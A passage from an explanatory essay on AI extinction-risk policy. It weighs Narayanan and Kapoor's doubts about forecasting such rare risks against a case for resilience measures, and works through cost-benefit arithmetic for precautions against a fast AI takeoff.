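Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, doubt that governments should use probabilities like the 5% at all. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. They write that estimates of the risk from AI are therefore guesswork, and the guesses vary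 enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

A good track record doesn't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the other was better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts. This is a serious problem for estimates of very rare events. It matters less for forecasts such as Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, though those also lack past cases to draw on.

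They also argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies more strongly to halting AI development than to spending public money on a cheap precaution. They don't object to forecasts of benchmark results or economic effects, where forecasters can build up a meaningful record.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. He added that good policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a fair addition, because a policy that suits a range of estimates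 has to work for the high ones too.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) favors resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. It proposes paying people to find software flaws, helping to defend hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. It argues that restricting access to powerful models would gain only a few months, because rivals and freely downloadable models soon catch up. It concedes that even this delay might help in the short run, that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the US government has a poor record on resilience.

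Resilience can also appeal to people who disagree about takeoff. Suppose the cheap precaution in the example also brought $8 billion of ordinary benefits, such as fewer cyberattacks by criminals. Its net cost would be $2 billion, and it would break even at a 0.7% chance of a fast takeoff instead of 3.3%. If the ordinary benefits exceeded the precaution's full $10 billion cost, a firm sceptic could support it for those benefits alone.

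However, Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is mainly about people misusing AI, and their measures might do much less against a superintelligence. If a fast takeoff had a 5% chance of happening and the precaution prevented only 1% of the damage, it would save $0.5 billion on average, which would not cover even the $2 billion. Governments can partly test the defences now by having trusted experts attack them with the best available AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should say beforehand how well the defences would have to hold up to change their mind about resilience.
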